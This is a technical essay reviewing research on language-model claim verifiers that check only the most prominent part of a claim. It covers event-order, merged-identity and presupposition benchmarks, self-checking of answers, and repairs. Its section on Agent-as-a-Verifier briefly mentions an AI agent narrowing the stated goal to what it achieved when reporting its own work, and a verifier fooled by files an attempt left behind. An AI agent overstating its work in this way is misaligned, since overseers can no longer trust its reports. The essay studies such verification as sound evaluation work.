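If a wrong acceptance is more than about 22 times as bad as a wrong rejection, rejecting everything is better than using either model. In practice, that means having a person check every claim.

The balance also depends on how common false claims are. If they make up a share $\pi$ of all claims, and a wrong acceptance costs $A$ and a wrong rejection $R$, the stricter model is the better choice when

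$$\frac{A}{R} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{H_{\text{lenient}} - H_{\text{strict}}}{F_{\text{lenient}} - F_{\text{strict}}}$$

With the figures above, the right-hand side is $4 \times 0.104/0.123$, or about 3.4. If only 20 of the 1,000 claims had a hidden false condition, the right-hand side would be about 41, because the stricter model would reject about 100 more true claims to catch two or three more false ones. A user who tests a verifier on equal numbers of true and false claims, and then uses it where false claims are rare, will probably choose too strict a threshold unless the calculation accounts for the difference in proportions.

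A more able verifier can make the choice easier. At its NLI4CT error rates, GPT-5.4 would accept about 23 of the 200 false claims and reject 158 of the 800 true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would make more errors of both kinds, so GPT-5.4 would be the better choice of the two however a user weighed those errors. Gemini 3.0 Flash would still be preferable to GPT-5.4 if a wrong acceptance were less than about 1.6 times as bad as a wrong rejection.

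## Extending the test to event order, merged identities, presuppositions and a model's own answers

Most of the evidence that verifiers check only the prominent part of a claim comes from test claims that one research group wrote. If verifiers do this generally, they should also do it on material that other people built for other purposes. That material includes true statements arranged in a misleading order, biographies that merge two people, and text that presupposes something false. Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model does this when it checks its own answers.

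### True statements in a misleading order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give an example with three events. Mike hit Amy, they broke up, and Amy then went to the movies with John. A rearranged account says that Amy went to the movies with John, then Mike hit her, then they broke up. All three statements are still true, but a reader will conclude that Mike hit Amy because she had gone out with John.

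Their benchmark, MontageLie, contains 1,303 source texts, which are transcripts of television series or passages of literature, each with a correct summary. They made the false accounts in four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini splits the correct summary into a chronological list of events.
2. A program shuffles the list by a chosen amount.
3. GPT-4o-mini writes up the shuffled list one event at a time, under the instruction that each new event happened after the earlier ones.
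4. GPT-4o-mini rewrites the true and false accounts in a different narrative style, such as flashback, without changing their meaning. An evaluator therefore can't succeed just by comparing the order of the sentences.

The amount of shuffling is the share of event pairs that are in the wrong order. For $n$ events, of which $\text{Inv}$ pairs are reversed, it is

$$D = \frac{\text{Inv}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

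In the story about Amy, two of the three pairs are reversed, so $D$ is 0.67. The benchmark has four levels of $D$, from 0.80–0.90, which should be the easiest to detect, down to 0.05–0.15. Ten events form 45 pairs, so an account with ten events reverses 36 to 40 pairs at the easiest level and only 3 to 6 at the hardest. Human annotators examined 200 of the false accounts. At each level, they judged that at least 96% differed in meaning from the correct summary and at least 98% kept the events themselves intact.

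Zheng and colleagues measured how well an evaluator separates true accounts from false ones by the area under its ROC curve. This is roughly the chance that it gives a true account a higher score than a false one, so 50% is guessing. The table shows some of the results:

| Evaluator | What it checks | Most shuffled | Least shuffled | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
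| Qwen3-32B | Whole text | 65.8 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Whole text | 61.1 | 54.4 | 58.7 |
| AlignScore | Each sentence | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| ROUGE-1 | Shared words | 53.9 | 54.1 | 54.0 |
| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | Each fact | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |

FActScore splits a text into short statements, checks each one separately, and reports the share that the source supports. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, FActScore did no better than guessing, although the same model scored 64% when given the whole text. This is probably because splitting the text discards the order of events.

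Even the scores slightly above 50% may have little to do with event order. ROUGE-1 ignores word order, yet it scored 54%, so the false accounts must also differ from the true ones in vocabulary. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the false accounts but not the original summaries. AlignScore did about equally well at every level of shuffling, which suggests its scores reflected similar differences. The larger language models did better on the more heavily shuffled accounts, so event order probably affected their scores to some extent.

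Zheng and colleagues propose DoveScore to fix fact-by-fact scoring. It separates descriptive facts from events, checks each against the source, checks whether the events happened in the order given, and combines the results into a weighted score. They report that it beats existing fine-grained methods by more than 8 points. But it beats GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text by only about 1 point, so most of the improvement comes from recovering information lost by splitting the text into facts.

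FActScore's failure here is almost the opposite of the shortcut, because it checks every stated fact. The cause is unclear for the models that read the whole text. The sources average about 4,200 words, so a model could easily have failed to find an event or to compare two events. The benchmark also has no false accounts in which a main event is wrong, so nobody can calculate an over-acceptance gap from it. The best evaluator was a small model from July 2024, and current models may do much better.

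A similar manipulation appears in *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), a benchmark for detecting misleading videos. In one case, someone moved footage of healthy plants to the start of a favourable product review, which made the product seem to have ruined them. The model tended to analyse branding, subtitles and small visual anomalies in detail but miss the false story. It failed to check everything that mattered, but the part it missed was the main message.

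### Two people in one biography

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked language models to write short biographies from Wikipedia passages for 500 names, each shared by several people (4.6 on average). A 13-billion-parameter Llama model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The first date belongs to a swimmer and the second to a figure in American football. The paragraph gets a FActScore of 100% because Wikipedia supports each statement for one Dick Hanley or the other, even though the person it describes never existed.

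A little logic explains why the paragraph passes. Let $B(x)$ mean that $x$ is a Dick Hanley born in 1936, and $D(x)$ that $x$ is a Dick Hanley who died in 1970. The paragraph asserts the statement on the left below, while separate checks establish only the one on the right:

$$\exists x\,\big(B(x) \wedge D(x)\big) \qquad\qquad \exists x\,B(x) \;\wedge\; \exists x\,D(x)$$

The left-hand statement entails the right-hand one, but not the reverse. A more capable verifier would not help if it still received the statements one at a time, because each is correctly supported for someone with that name. Chiang and Lee point out that checking each citation has the same weakness.

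Their alternative, D-FActScore, groups the statements that a reader would take to be about one person. It then finds the person who best matches each group and checks the whole group against only that person's page. One biography of a "John Hemming" combined a historian's birth and childhood with the school and university degree of two other men. It scored 100% under FActScore and 71% under D-FActScore.

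Three annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models. An automatic version of D-FActScore scored the same biographies:

| Model | FActScore, human | D-FActScore, human | D-FActScore, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 96.3 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 86.4 |
| Tulu 2, 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 88.5 |

Merging is common enough in these biographies to matter, but the automatic score understates it. In their abstract, Chiang and Lee report a drop of more than 10% for four open models. With their default prompts and all 500 names, the automatic drops range from 2.3 to 8.6 points. Only the 13-billion-parameter Llama model ever drops by more than 10 points. It drops by 16.4 points in the human evaluation, and by 11.1 in the automatic one when the examples in the prompt used unambiguous names. All these models date from 2023 or earlier,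 so the figures don't show how often a current model would merge two people.

Another way to keep identities separate is to add context to each statement. "He died in 1970" becomes "Dick Hanley, the swimmer, died in 1970", which a verifier can identify as false. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze note in *DnDScore* that this works against splitting, which is meant to isolate one fact at a time. The longer statement asserts both that Hanley was a swimmer and that he died in 1970, so a verifier that checks only the most prominent part of a claim could confirm one of these facts and skip the other.

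### What a claim takes for granted

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted instead of asserting, and the negated sentence usually takes it for granted too. "The 1928 Oscar went to a Bollywood film" and "The 1928 Oscar didn't go to a Bollywood film" both take for granted that there was an Oscar in 1928.

*If We May De-Presuppose* (Roy Dipta and Ferraro, 2025) uses the first kind of claim as its example. A verifier might check only whether a Bollywood film won an Oscar, and not whether the Oscars existed yet (they were first awarded in 1929). Skipping that check does little harm here, because the verifier would find no Bollywood winner and could reject the claim anyway. The negative version, that no Bollywood film won, is a better test, because a verifier that looked only for a Bollywood winner would find none and accept the claim, along with its false presupposition that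 the award existed.

Their method has a language model turn the claim into questions, such as "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?" A second step rewrites each question to remove its presuppositions. The rewritten question asks whether there was an Oscar in 1928, then whether a Bollywood film won it, and only then which film. A reasoning model receives the claim, the evidence and the questions, and gives a verdict.

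Roy Dipta and Ferraro tested this on biomedical claims from BioNLI and Wikipedia claims from WiCE. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported claims. Over the 18 combinations of model, prompt and dataset in their full results, adding ordinary questions raised balanced accuracy by 2.3 points on average. Removing the presuppositions added another 0.7 points on average, ranging from −1.8 to +3.5. Compared with ordinary questions, this second step lowered accuracy in four settings, all on WiCE, and made no difference in a fifth, although they state that it helps in every setting.

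Part of the total gain comes from a stricter threshold for accepting claims. With one prompt on the full BioNLI set, QwQ-32B rejected 50.8% of the unsupported claims without questions and 68.4% with the complete method. It also accepted fewer supported claims, 87.0% instead of 93.9%. Balanced accuracy rose by 5.4 points, but the sensitivity index $d'$, which measures how well the model distinguishes supported from unsupported claims regardless of its threshold, rose only from 1.57 to 1.61. With the other two prompts, $d'$ rose by 0.10 and 0.07.

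These results provide little evidence about false presuppositions in particular, because neither set of claims was built to contain them. The researchers also didn't check by hand whether the rewritten questions were free of presuppositions. They did find a failure more relevant to the shortcut. In some cases, the model was given the list of questions but overlooked some of them and reached the wrong verdict.

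Research on questions tests false presuppositions more directly. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that models rarely point out a false presupposition when asked only to answer the question. The researchers then isolated the presuppositions and had models judge each as true or false. This resembles submitting a false addition as a separate claim, the most direct test for early stopping.

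Without supporting documents, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 92.3% of the false presuppositions in Syn-QA², a set built from Wikidata entries, and 93% of those in Cancer-Myth. So, as early stopping predicts, the model often rejects a falsehood when it is the whole statement, even though models tend to accept such falsehoods inside a question.

Gemini accepted 74% of the true presuppositions on Syn-QA² but only 32.8% on Cancer-Myth. Since it rejected two thirds of the true presuppositions on Cancer-Myth, its rejection of a false one there is weak evidence that it can tell false presuppositions from true ones. The Syn-QA² result is more convincing, but even there, a model that answers a question isn't necessarily judging its premise, and may go along with a doubtful one to be helpful. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites earlier work on health questions in which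 models agreed with false claims more often when users presupposed them more strongly.

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen conclude that the checking step rejects whatever it can't prove, much as the closed-world rule requires. When most presuppositions are true, this can produce more wrong rejections than correct ones. In a sample of 100 real user questions, about 13% had a false presupposition. If the same were true of 130 out of 1,000 questions, each with a single presupposition, Gemini at its Syn-QA² rates would correctly reject about 120 presuppositions and wrongly reject about 226. When the researchers weighted the quality of the final answers by the same 13%, answering directly was the best of the methods they tested.

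### A model's check of its own answers

Liu and colleagues reasoned that if salient-constraint checking is a general tendency, a model should also accept its own wrong solutions without checking every condition. They had GPT-4o-mini solve 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 200 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The model then judged each solution under a baseline prompt and under versions of the closed-world and open-world prompts.

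The published counts list the errors in an unusual way, but the number of wrong and correct answers the model accepted can be worked out from them:

| Problems | Prompt | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Open-world | 61 of 129 (47%) | 42 of 69 (61%) |
| GPQA | Baseline | 54 of 129 (42%) | 43 of 69 (62%) |
| GPQA | Closed-world | 41 of 129 (32%) | 39 of 69 (57%) |
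| AIME | Open-world | 67 of 173 (39%) | 22 of 27 (81%) |
| AIME | Baseline | 56 of 173 (32%) | 21 of 27 (78%) |
| AIME | Closed-world | 42 of 173 (24%) | 19 of 27 (70%) |

For wrong answers, the three prompts rank in the same order as in the experiment with scientific claims, with the baseline again in the middle. On AIME, $d'$ is about 1.2 under all three, so the prompts seem to have moved the model's threshold without improving its judgement. On GPQA, $d'$ is between 0.3 and 0.6, which means the model could barely tell its correct answers from its wrong ones.

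Liu and colleagues instead emphasise F1, which is very low: 0.218 on GPQA and 0.287 on AIME at baseline. The main reason is the way they count. If the model rejected a wrong answer but misidentified the mistake, they counted this "lucky catch" as a false positive. On GPQA, 56 of the 75 wrong answers that it rejected at baseline were lucky catches. With $TP$ for valid rejections, $FP$ for false positives and $FN$ for wrong answers accepted,

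$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{2 \times 19}{2 \times 19 + 82 + 54} = 0.218$$

If only the verdict mattered, $TP$ would be 75 and $FP$ would be 26, and F1 would be 0.65. The same change would raise it to 0.79 on AIME. (Liu and colleagues describe their figure as macro-F1, which would average in a score for acceptances, but it matches the score for rejections alone.)

Because of this counting, they also misjudge the closed-world prompt. They cite its 94 false positives on GPQA and 101 on AIME as evidence that it made the model reject too many correct solutions. But only 30 of the GPQA cases and 8 of the AIME cases were correct solutions. The model had solved only 27 AIME problems, so it couldn't have rejected 101 correct solutions.

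They also conclude that the closed-world prompt improved the reasoning behind rejections. Among the wrong GPQA answers that the model rejected, the share for which it found the real mistake rose from 19 of 75 (25%) to 24 of 88 (27%). On AIME it rose from 26% to 29%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The larger difficulty is that nobody identified a salient constraint in these solutions. The error in a wrong proof or calculation may be central or in a minor step, and the counts don't distinguish the two. GPT-4o-mini was also a weak solver, with 35% of the GPQA questions and 13.5% of the AIME problems right. The AIME score is well below the 25 to 35% that Liu and colleagues state for the two sets. A model that can't solve a problem may check every step of its solution and repeat the same mistake.

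Another model, GPT-5-mini, labelled whether each verdict was right and whether the reasoning for a rejection found the real error. Liu and colleagues justify this by noting that it solved over 90% of the problems in each set, but solving a problem differs from locating the error in someone else's solution, and they report no human check of the labels. If GPT-5-mini mislabelled 5% of the AIME answers, that would be 10 answers, which is large relative to the 27 counted as correct. The experiment shows that one dated model often accepted its own mistakes, but this might be due to either the shortcut or a lack of ability.

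### Skipped constraints and missing relations

The cases differ in whether the false part appears in the text as something a verifier could check by itself:

| Case | What is false | Where the text conveys it | Can separate checks of the stated parts catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer trial | Women of any background are eligible | In a phrase of its own | Yes |
| False presupposition | There was an Oscar in 1928 | In the wording, taken for granted | Yes, if someone lists it as a part |
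| Merged biography | One man was born in 1936 and died in 1970 | In the shared name | No |
| Misleading order | Amy's outing came before the blow | In the sequence of sentences | No |
| Model's own answer | Some step or result | Not recorded | Unknown |

Of these four extensions, only presuppositions come close to the original definition of the shortcut. A claim that someone won an award can be true only if the award exists, and the award's existence is less prominent in the claim than who won it.

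In the merged biography and the misleading story, the falsehood lies in how the parts are related. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) calls content misleading if it is factually correct but conveys a false or unsupported meaning. Its example is a sentence about a couple's fight and break-up, which is misleading if the man had decided to leave before the fight. The sentence is literally compatible with the facts, but a reader infers from the order that the fight caused the break-up.

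Some sentences state a relation between facts outright, as in Chiang and Lee's example that Tokyo has about 14 million people because no mountain in Japan is higher than Mount Fuji. Both facts are true, but the causal claim is false. A verifier that confirmed the two facts and ignored the causal claim would skip part of what the sentence asserts, but so would a program that split the sentence into those two facts before verification.

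Even the closed-world rule can accept these texts. It lets each constraint draw on different evidence, so one Dick Hanley's page can support the birth date and another's the death date. The rule rejects the biography only if the list of constraints requires both dates to belong to the same man, and it rejects the story about Amy only if the list includes the order of events. A verifier could therefore check every item on its list, show no over-acceptance gap on claims like the one about the trial, and still do no better than guessing on MontageLie.

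## Repairing a verifier that skips constraints

If a verifier skips part of a claim, the obvious repair is to give it the parts one at a time. This takes only an instruction in the prompt or a few more calls to a model. Other repairs apply rules to the finished verdict, add a second check, have several models draw up and test a list of requirements, or retrain the verifier. Almost any of these repairs can make a verifier accept fewer false claims, but it is hard to do this without making it reject more true ones.

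### Splitting the claim

When a tester submits each part of a claim separately, even a verifier that checks only the most prominent part of a claim will check them all. A program can then combine the results, accepting the original claim only if every part passes.

Decomposition works only if the subclaims go to the verifier separately. In their decomposition prompts, Liu and colleagues asked Gemini 3.0 Flash for a list of subclaims, a brief reason and a verdict in a single reply. The reply format doesn't include a verdict on each subclaim, so a model can list the nationality condition and still not check it. That may be one reason decomposition made Gemini more lenient under the open-world rule.

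The split also has to be complete. Here are two ways to divide the false claim about the breast cancer trial:

| Part | Eligibility criteria | Split A | Split B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial is for HER2-positive invasive breast cancer. | Support it | Included | Included |
| The trial admits women with a primary tumour over 2 cm. | Support it | Included | Included |
| Women can enrol whatever their geographic or ethnic background. | Contradict it | Included | Left out |
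| Verdict on the whole claim | | Reject | Accept |

With split B, even a perfect verifier accepts the claim, because the split omits the false condition. The splitter is usually a language model too, and it may leave out the least prominent part of a claim. Splitting then only moves the shortcut from the verifier to the splitter. If a splitter drops the false condition from one claim in ten, a perfect check of the remaining parts will still accept 10% of adversarial negatives, about the same share as GPT-5.4 accepted without any splitting (9 to 12%).

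The part about tumour size has also lost some of its meaning. In the original claim, it helps describe a group of women who are all eligible, but by itself it is true as long as the trial admits *some* women with tumours of that size. As with merged biographies and misleading event orders, the remedy is to list the relation as a separate part, but the splitter must first detect it.

### Finding evidence for each part

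Earlier studies disagree about whether splitting claims into parts helps. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, suspected that it depends on whether each part comes with its own evidence and whether the verdicts on the parts are right. They paired 399 claims that people posted on Twitter during five breaking news events with news articles from within two days of each event. GPT-3.5 split the claims into 1,169 parts. Annotators labelled each part true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences that justified the label.

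According to one of these claims, four French cartoonists died in the attack on *Charlie Hebdo* and the editor was critically wounded. The part about the deaths is true and the part about the editor is false, so this real rumour has much the same form as an adversarial negative.

Qwen3-14B judged the whole claims, apart from those labelled unverified. With undivided claims, its F1 score was 56.4. The table gives its scores when the prompt also contained the parts:

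| Evidence in the prompt | Annotators' labels for the parts | No labels | Labels predicted by Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to each part | 62.7 | 54.9 | 59.6 |
| All of it, repeated after each part | 58.7 | 58.1 | 43.4 |

The main result is a score of 62.7, a gain of about 6 points. With repeated evidence, the gain was only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting claims helps when the evidence is matched to the parts and the labels are reliable.

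Qwen scored 62.7 only when it was given the correct label for every part, which is most of what a verifier is supposed to work out. That score is still low, so either Qwen combined the labels badly or the labels of the parts often don't determine the label of the claim. A program that rejected every claim with a false part would help show which, but the researchers leave that comparison to future work. Without the labels, matched evidence gave a lower F1 than no splitting, although balanced accuracy was slightly higher (62.2% against 60.7%).

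The last column isn't directly comparable with the others because it comes from a smaller test portion. Judging by the published percentages, that portion contained only 55 claims labelled true or false, compared with 274 in the full set.

The scores for Qwen's predicted labels are also inconsistent with the dataset summary. Qwen reportedly caught 31.4% of the false parts, and 27.6% of the parts it called false were false. Together with the share of parts it called false, these rates imply that 51 of the 240 test parts (21%) were false, but the summary gives 8.7%. Since 20.5% of the *whole* claims in the test portion are false, the researchers may have scored each part against the label of the claim it came from. If so, Qwen was marked wrong for recognising a true part of a false claim, and its real performance on the parts is unknown.

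Two other datasets had no labels or matched evidence for the parts of each claim. Splitting the claims and repeating the evidence for each part lowered F1 by 6.7 points on MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, and made no clear difference on COVID-Fact. The loss may come from prompt length. MMM-Fact claims had six to ten sources each and about two parts, so repeating the evidence roughly doubled an already long prompt, while COVID-Fact has one source per claim. A tester could check this explanation by repeating the evidence without splitting the claim.

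When a verifier checks each part of a claim against a long trial report, someone has to select the evidence for each part, and a poor selection can leave out the line that contradicts that part. This matters little for a list of five eligibility criteria, because the verifier can read the whole list for every part.

### Overruling the verdict

Rules applied after the verdict need no training and few extra calls. The model that Pavlíček and colleagues tested returns a verdict, a stance and confidence for each passage, and an estimate of how much of the claim the evidence covers. A program replaces the verdict with "not enough information" if it breaks one of four rules:

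- Stance: a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage to which the model gave the same stance with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- Coverage: a verdict of "supported" needs the model to report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
- Conflict: if passages point in opposite directions, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence", and that verdict needs passages on both sides.
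- Attribution: if the claim contains a word such as "said" or "declared", a second call must confirm that the passages establish who made the statement and when.

On the 100 AVeriTeC claims, these rules reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65. The attribution rule caused most of the drop. Across all three datasets, it overruled ten verdicts, seven of which had been correct. The program applied it to the claim "35% of revenue goes to states" because it misclassified "states" as a reporting verb. The conflict rule overruled five verdicts, all of which had been wrong.

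The coverage rule, the one meant to catch skipped constraints, never took effect in this run. It relies on the model's own estimate of coverage, and a model that has missed the nationality condition will probably miss it again when making that estimate. The rule can also overrule verdicts it should leave alone. When ten models judged identical evidence, it overruled 15 verdicts by Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta that often reported low coverage for claims it had labeled supported. All the rules together reduced that model's correct verdicts by a net 15.

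Part of the loss on AVeriTeC comes from verdicts that change from "refuted" to "not enough information." That part would disappear for a user who only accepts or rejects claims under the closed-world rule, because the rule rejects a claim with either verdict.

In the five saved replies where the model's reasoning was that a claim was false but its verdict was "supported", its stances on the passages agreed with its reasoning. If the program had computed the verdicts from those stances, all five would have been correct. A tester can do the same with constraints by asking the model to judge each one separately and having a program combine the judgements. This prevents the model from accepting a claim after finding a contradiction, although it can still leave a constraint off the list.

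### Checking acceptances a second time

*CoVer* runs a second check on the claims its first stage accepts, rejecting a claim unless the supporting evidence directly establishes its central proposition. A false detail elsewhere in the claim could still pass both stages.

Removing the second check reportedly lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 88.5% on FEVER, and from 88.5% to 68.5% on a task of deciding which of several users' notes on a social media post deserves priority. On the other five test sets, accuracy fell by 0 to 3.5 points.

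But removing the check as described can't explain the largest losses. The check can only turn acceptances into rejections, so the system should accept at least as many correct items without it. The three scores published for each version on the notes task fit a sample of 200 items, of which 94 should be accepted. With the check, the system accepted all 94 and rejected 83 of the other 106. Without the check, the system accepted only 61 of the 94 and rejected 76 of the 106. On FEVER, acceptance of true claims also fell without the check, from about 92% to 86%. Something else must have differed between the two versions, so the size of the check's own effect is unknown.

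Accuracy is a poor measure of such repairs because, when most claims are false, a system can raise its accuracy just by rejecting more of them. This may have happened on another of the test sets, where systems judge whether posts are true when users' notes about them conflict, and fewer than a fifth of the posts are true. CoVer's accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 82.8% for the next-best system, which weighs the credibility of sources. But the published scores imply that CoVer accepted only 11 of the 35 true posts, while the other system accepted 23.

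### Listing the requirements first

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of the incomplete list with a system that judges the work of AI agents, such as a program written for a given task. One language model turns the task description into a list of requirements. This model is given neither the agent's work nor the agent's account of it, so the agent can't narrow the goal to what it achieved.

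A critic then attacks the list. If the requirements are $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_n$ and $c$ is the claim that the task is done, the critic looks for a possible situation $s$ of either kind:

$$\text{insufficient:}\quad s \models \bigwedge_i \varphi_i \ \text{ and }\ s \not\models c \qquad\qquad \text{over-strict:}\quad s \models c \ \text{ and }\ s \not\models \varphi_i \text{ for some } i$$

A list of requirements is insufficient if work can meet all of them and still be wrong, and over-strict if work can be right but fail one. The same test shows that split B is insufficient. The actual trial, for HER2-positive invasive breast cancer, admits women with tumours over 2 cm, but only if they are Japanese. Every part on the list is therefore true, but the claim is false. A list that required hospitals outside Japan would be over-strict, because a trial could run in one country and admit women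 of any background.

Other models then propose a test for each requirement, run it and review the result. A program computes the verdict, and a failed or unavailable test never counts as a pass.

Sun and colleagues first used the system to choose among five recorded attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. Of the 36 tasks with both successful and failed attempts, it succeeded on 30. A method that uses the same model to score attempts from their written records succeeded on 24. A task counted as a success if any successful attempt was among those tied for first place, so a verifier that gave all five attempts the same grade would have scored 36 out of 36. This rule somewhat favours the new system in the comparison.

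They also attached the system to an agent while it worked, so that the agent received any failed checks and could correct itself:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved by the agent alone | Solved with the verifier | Solved only with / only without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 / 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 / 6 |
| CyberGym | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 / 3 |

None of the three differences is quite significant at the 5% level by McNemar's test, but chance is unlikely to explain all three together ($p \approx 0.001$). Extra effort is a more plausible alternative explanation. The runs with the verifier took about ten times as long, and on two of the benchmarks the system sent the agent back to work up to three times if it tried to stop without approval. There was no comparison with an agent that had the same extra time but no verifier.

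One case closely resembles a skipped constraint. The task was to write a fast function for finding a matrix's dominant eigenvector, a direction the matrix only stretches. The result had to satisfy a stated equation. A candidate passed all the official tests, which checked the equation on only one random matrix of each size. Agent-as-a-Verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one, with entries as large as $5 \times 10^{23}$, for which the equation failed.

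The system also makes familiar mistakes. On two of the six tasks it got wrong, it approved a failed attempt because it relied on files the attempt had left behind. On two others, it rejected the only successful attempt because it read one clause of the task too literally, much as an overcautious verifier rejects a true claim over an unstated detail. On the last two, it couldn't run the decisive tests.

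Adapting this to claim verification requires one change. The model that lists the requirements must see the claim, since the requirements come from it, but should not see the evidence. A model that reads both together may list only the conditions that the evidence suggests. A second model could then criticize the list, a third could check each item, and a program could compute the verdict. Sun and colleagues tested only agents' work and haven't yet measured what each stage contributes, so we don't know whether the list itself would help a claim verifier.

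### Training on compositional claims

Retraining is the most expensive repair and the least documented. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on compositional examples in two ways: supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce worked examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct answers. They report that both methods made the model reject more claims of all kinds without improving its reasoning. They give no figures for this, including accuracies, the number of examples or the proportion of true claims.

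The proportion matters because their generation method produces only false claims. If most of the training claims were false, rejecting more claims was the easiest way for the model to do better. Rewarding only the verdict also rewards lucky rejections. A reward for naming the contradicted constraint and quoting the line that contradicts it would be harder to earn without checking.

They suggest two reasons why models take the shortcut. First, in the scientific text that models learn from, a claim whose main point is supported is rarely false in other respects, so checking the main point is nearly always enough. Second, most training tasks reward models for finding some support for a claim, so models get little practice checking that every part of it is supported.

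Nobody has tested either idea, but some developers publish their open models from both before and after training with rewards, so a comparison is feasible. If the over-acceptance gap comes from the text, it should already be present before that training, whereas a gap that comes from the rewards should appear or widen during it.

A more direct experiment would train two copies of one model on equal numbers of true and false claims. One copy would see errors only in the main assertion, while the other would see half of them in other parts of the claim. If lack of practice is the problem, the second copy should accept fewer adversarial negatives while accepting true claims at the same rate. This should also hold for a kind of evidence absent from training, such as tables if the model was trained on trial reports. Otherwise, the second copy may only have learned the style of the test claims.

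The attempt with Qwen3-8B was an informal version of this experiment. It supplied the kind of example that is missing according to the hypothesis, but the model's checking didn't improve. That counts slightly against the hypothesis, unless the training was too short or contained too few true claims, which nobody can judge without the figures.

### An acceptance test for any repair

A repair works if the verifier accepts fewer adversarial negatives and still accepts as many of the matched true claims. Let $F$ be the share of adversarial negatives it accepts, $H$ the share of matched true claims it accepts, and $m$ the largest loss of true claims that the user will tolerate. The repair passes if

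$$F_{\text{after}} < F_{\text{before}} \quad\text{and}\quad H_{\text{after}} \ge H_{\text{before}} - m$$

The condition on $H$ matters most because it distinguishes a better verifier from a stricter one. Suppose a repair lowered the share of NLI4CT's adversarial negatives that Gemini 3.0 Flash accepts from 26% to 15%. Under the equal-spread model of signal detection, a stricter threshold alone could do that, but it would also lower the share of true claims accepted from 86% to about 75%. A repaired verifier that accepts 75% of true claims has therefore only become stricter, while one that still accepts 86% has become better at telling true claims from false.

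If both rates fall, a fair comparison uses the original verifier at a threshold that gives it the same $H$ as the repaired one. This is easy when the verifier returns probabilities, because the tester can adjust the threshold. For other verifiers, a stricter prompt can be a rough substitute.

Showing that $H$ is unchanged takes more than a small sample of true claims. If the repair changes 10% of the verdicts on true claims, equally in both directions, the tester needs about 250 true claims for an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of more than 5 points. The tester should run the same claims through the verifier before and after the repair, and should run them through the unrepaired verifier twice, since some verdicts will change without any repair.

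A repair that uses more calls should be compared with a baseline that uses the same number. *CoVer* reports that a simple baseline rose from 59.8% to 78.0% on prioritising notes when it used as many calls as the proposed system and took a majority vote. The test should also use new claims. Anyone who has adjusted a prompt or rule until it catches the nationality condition in the breast cancer trial needs claims about other trials to find out whether it catches anything else.
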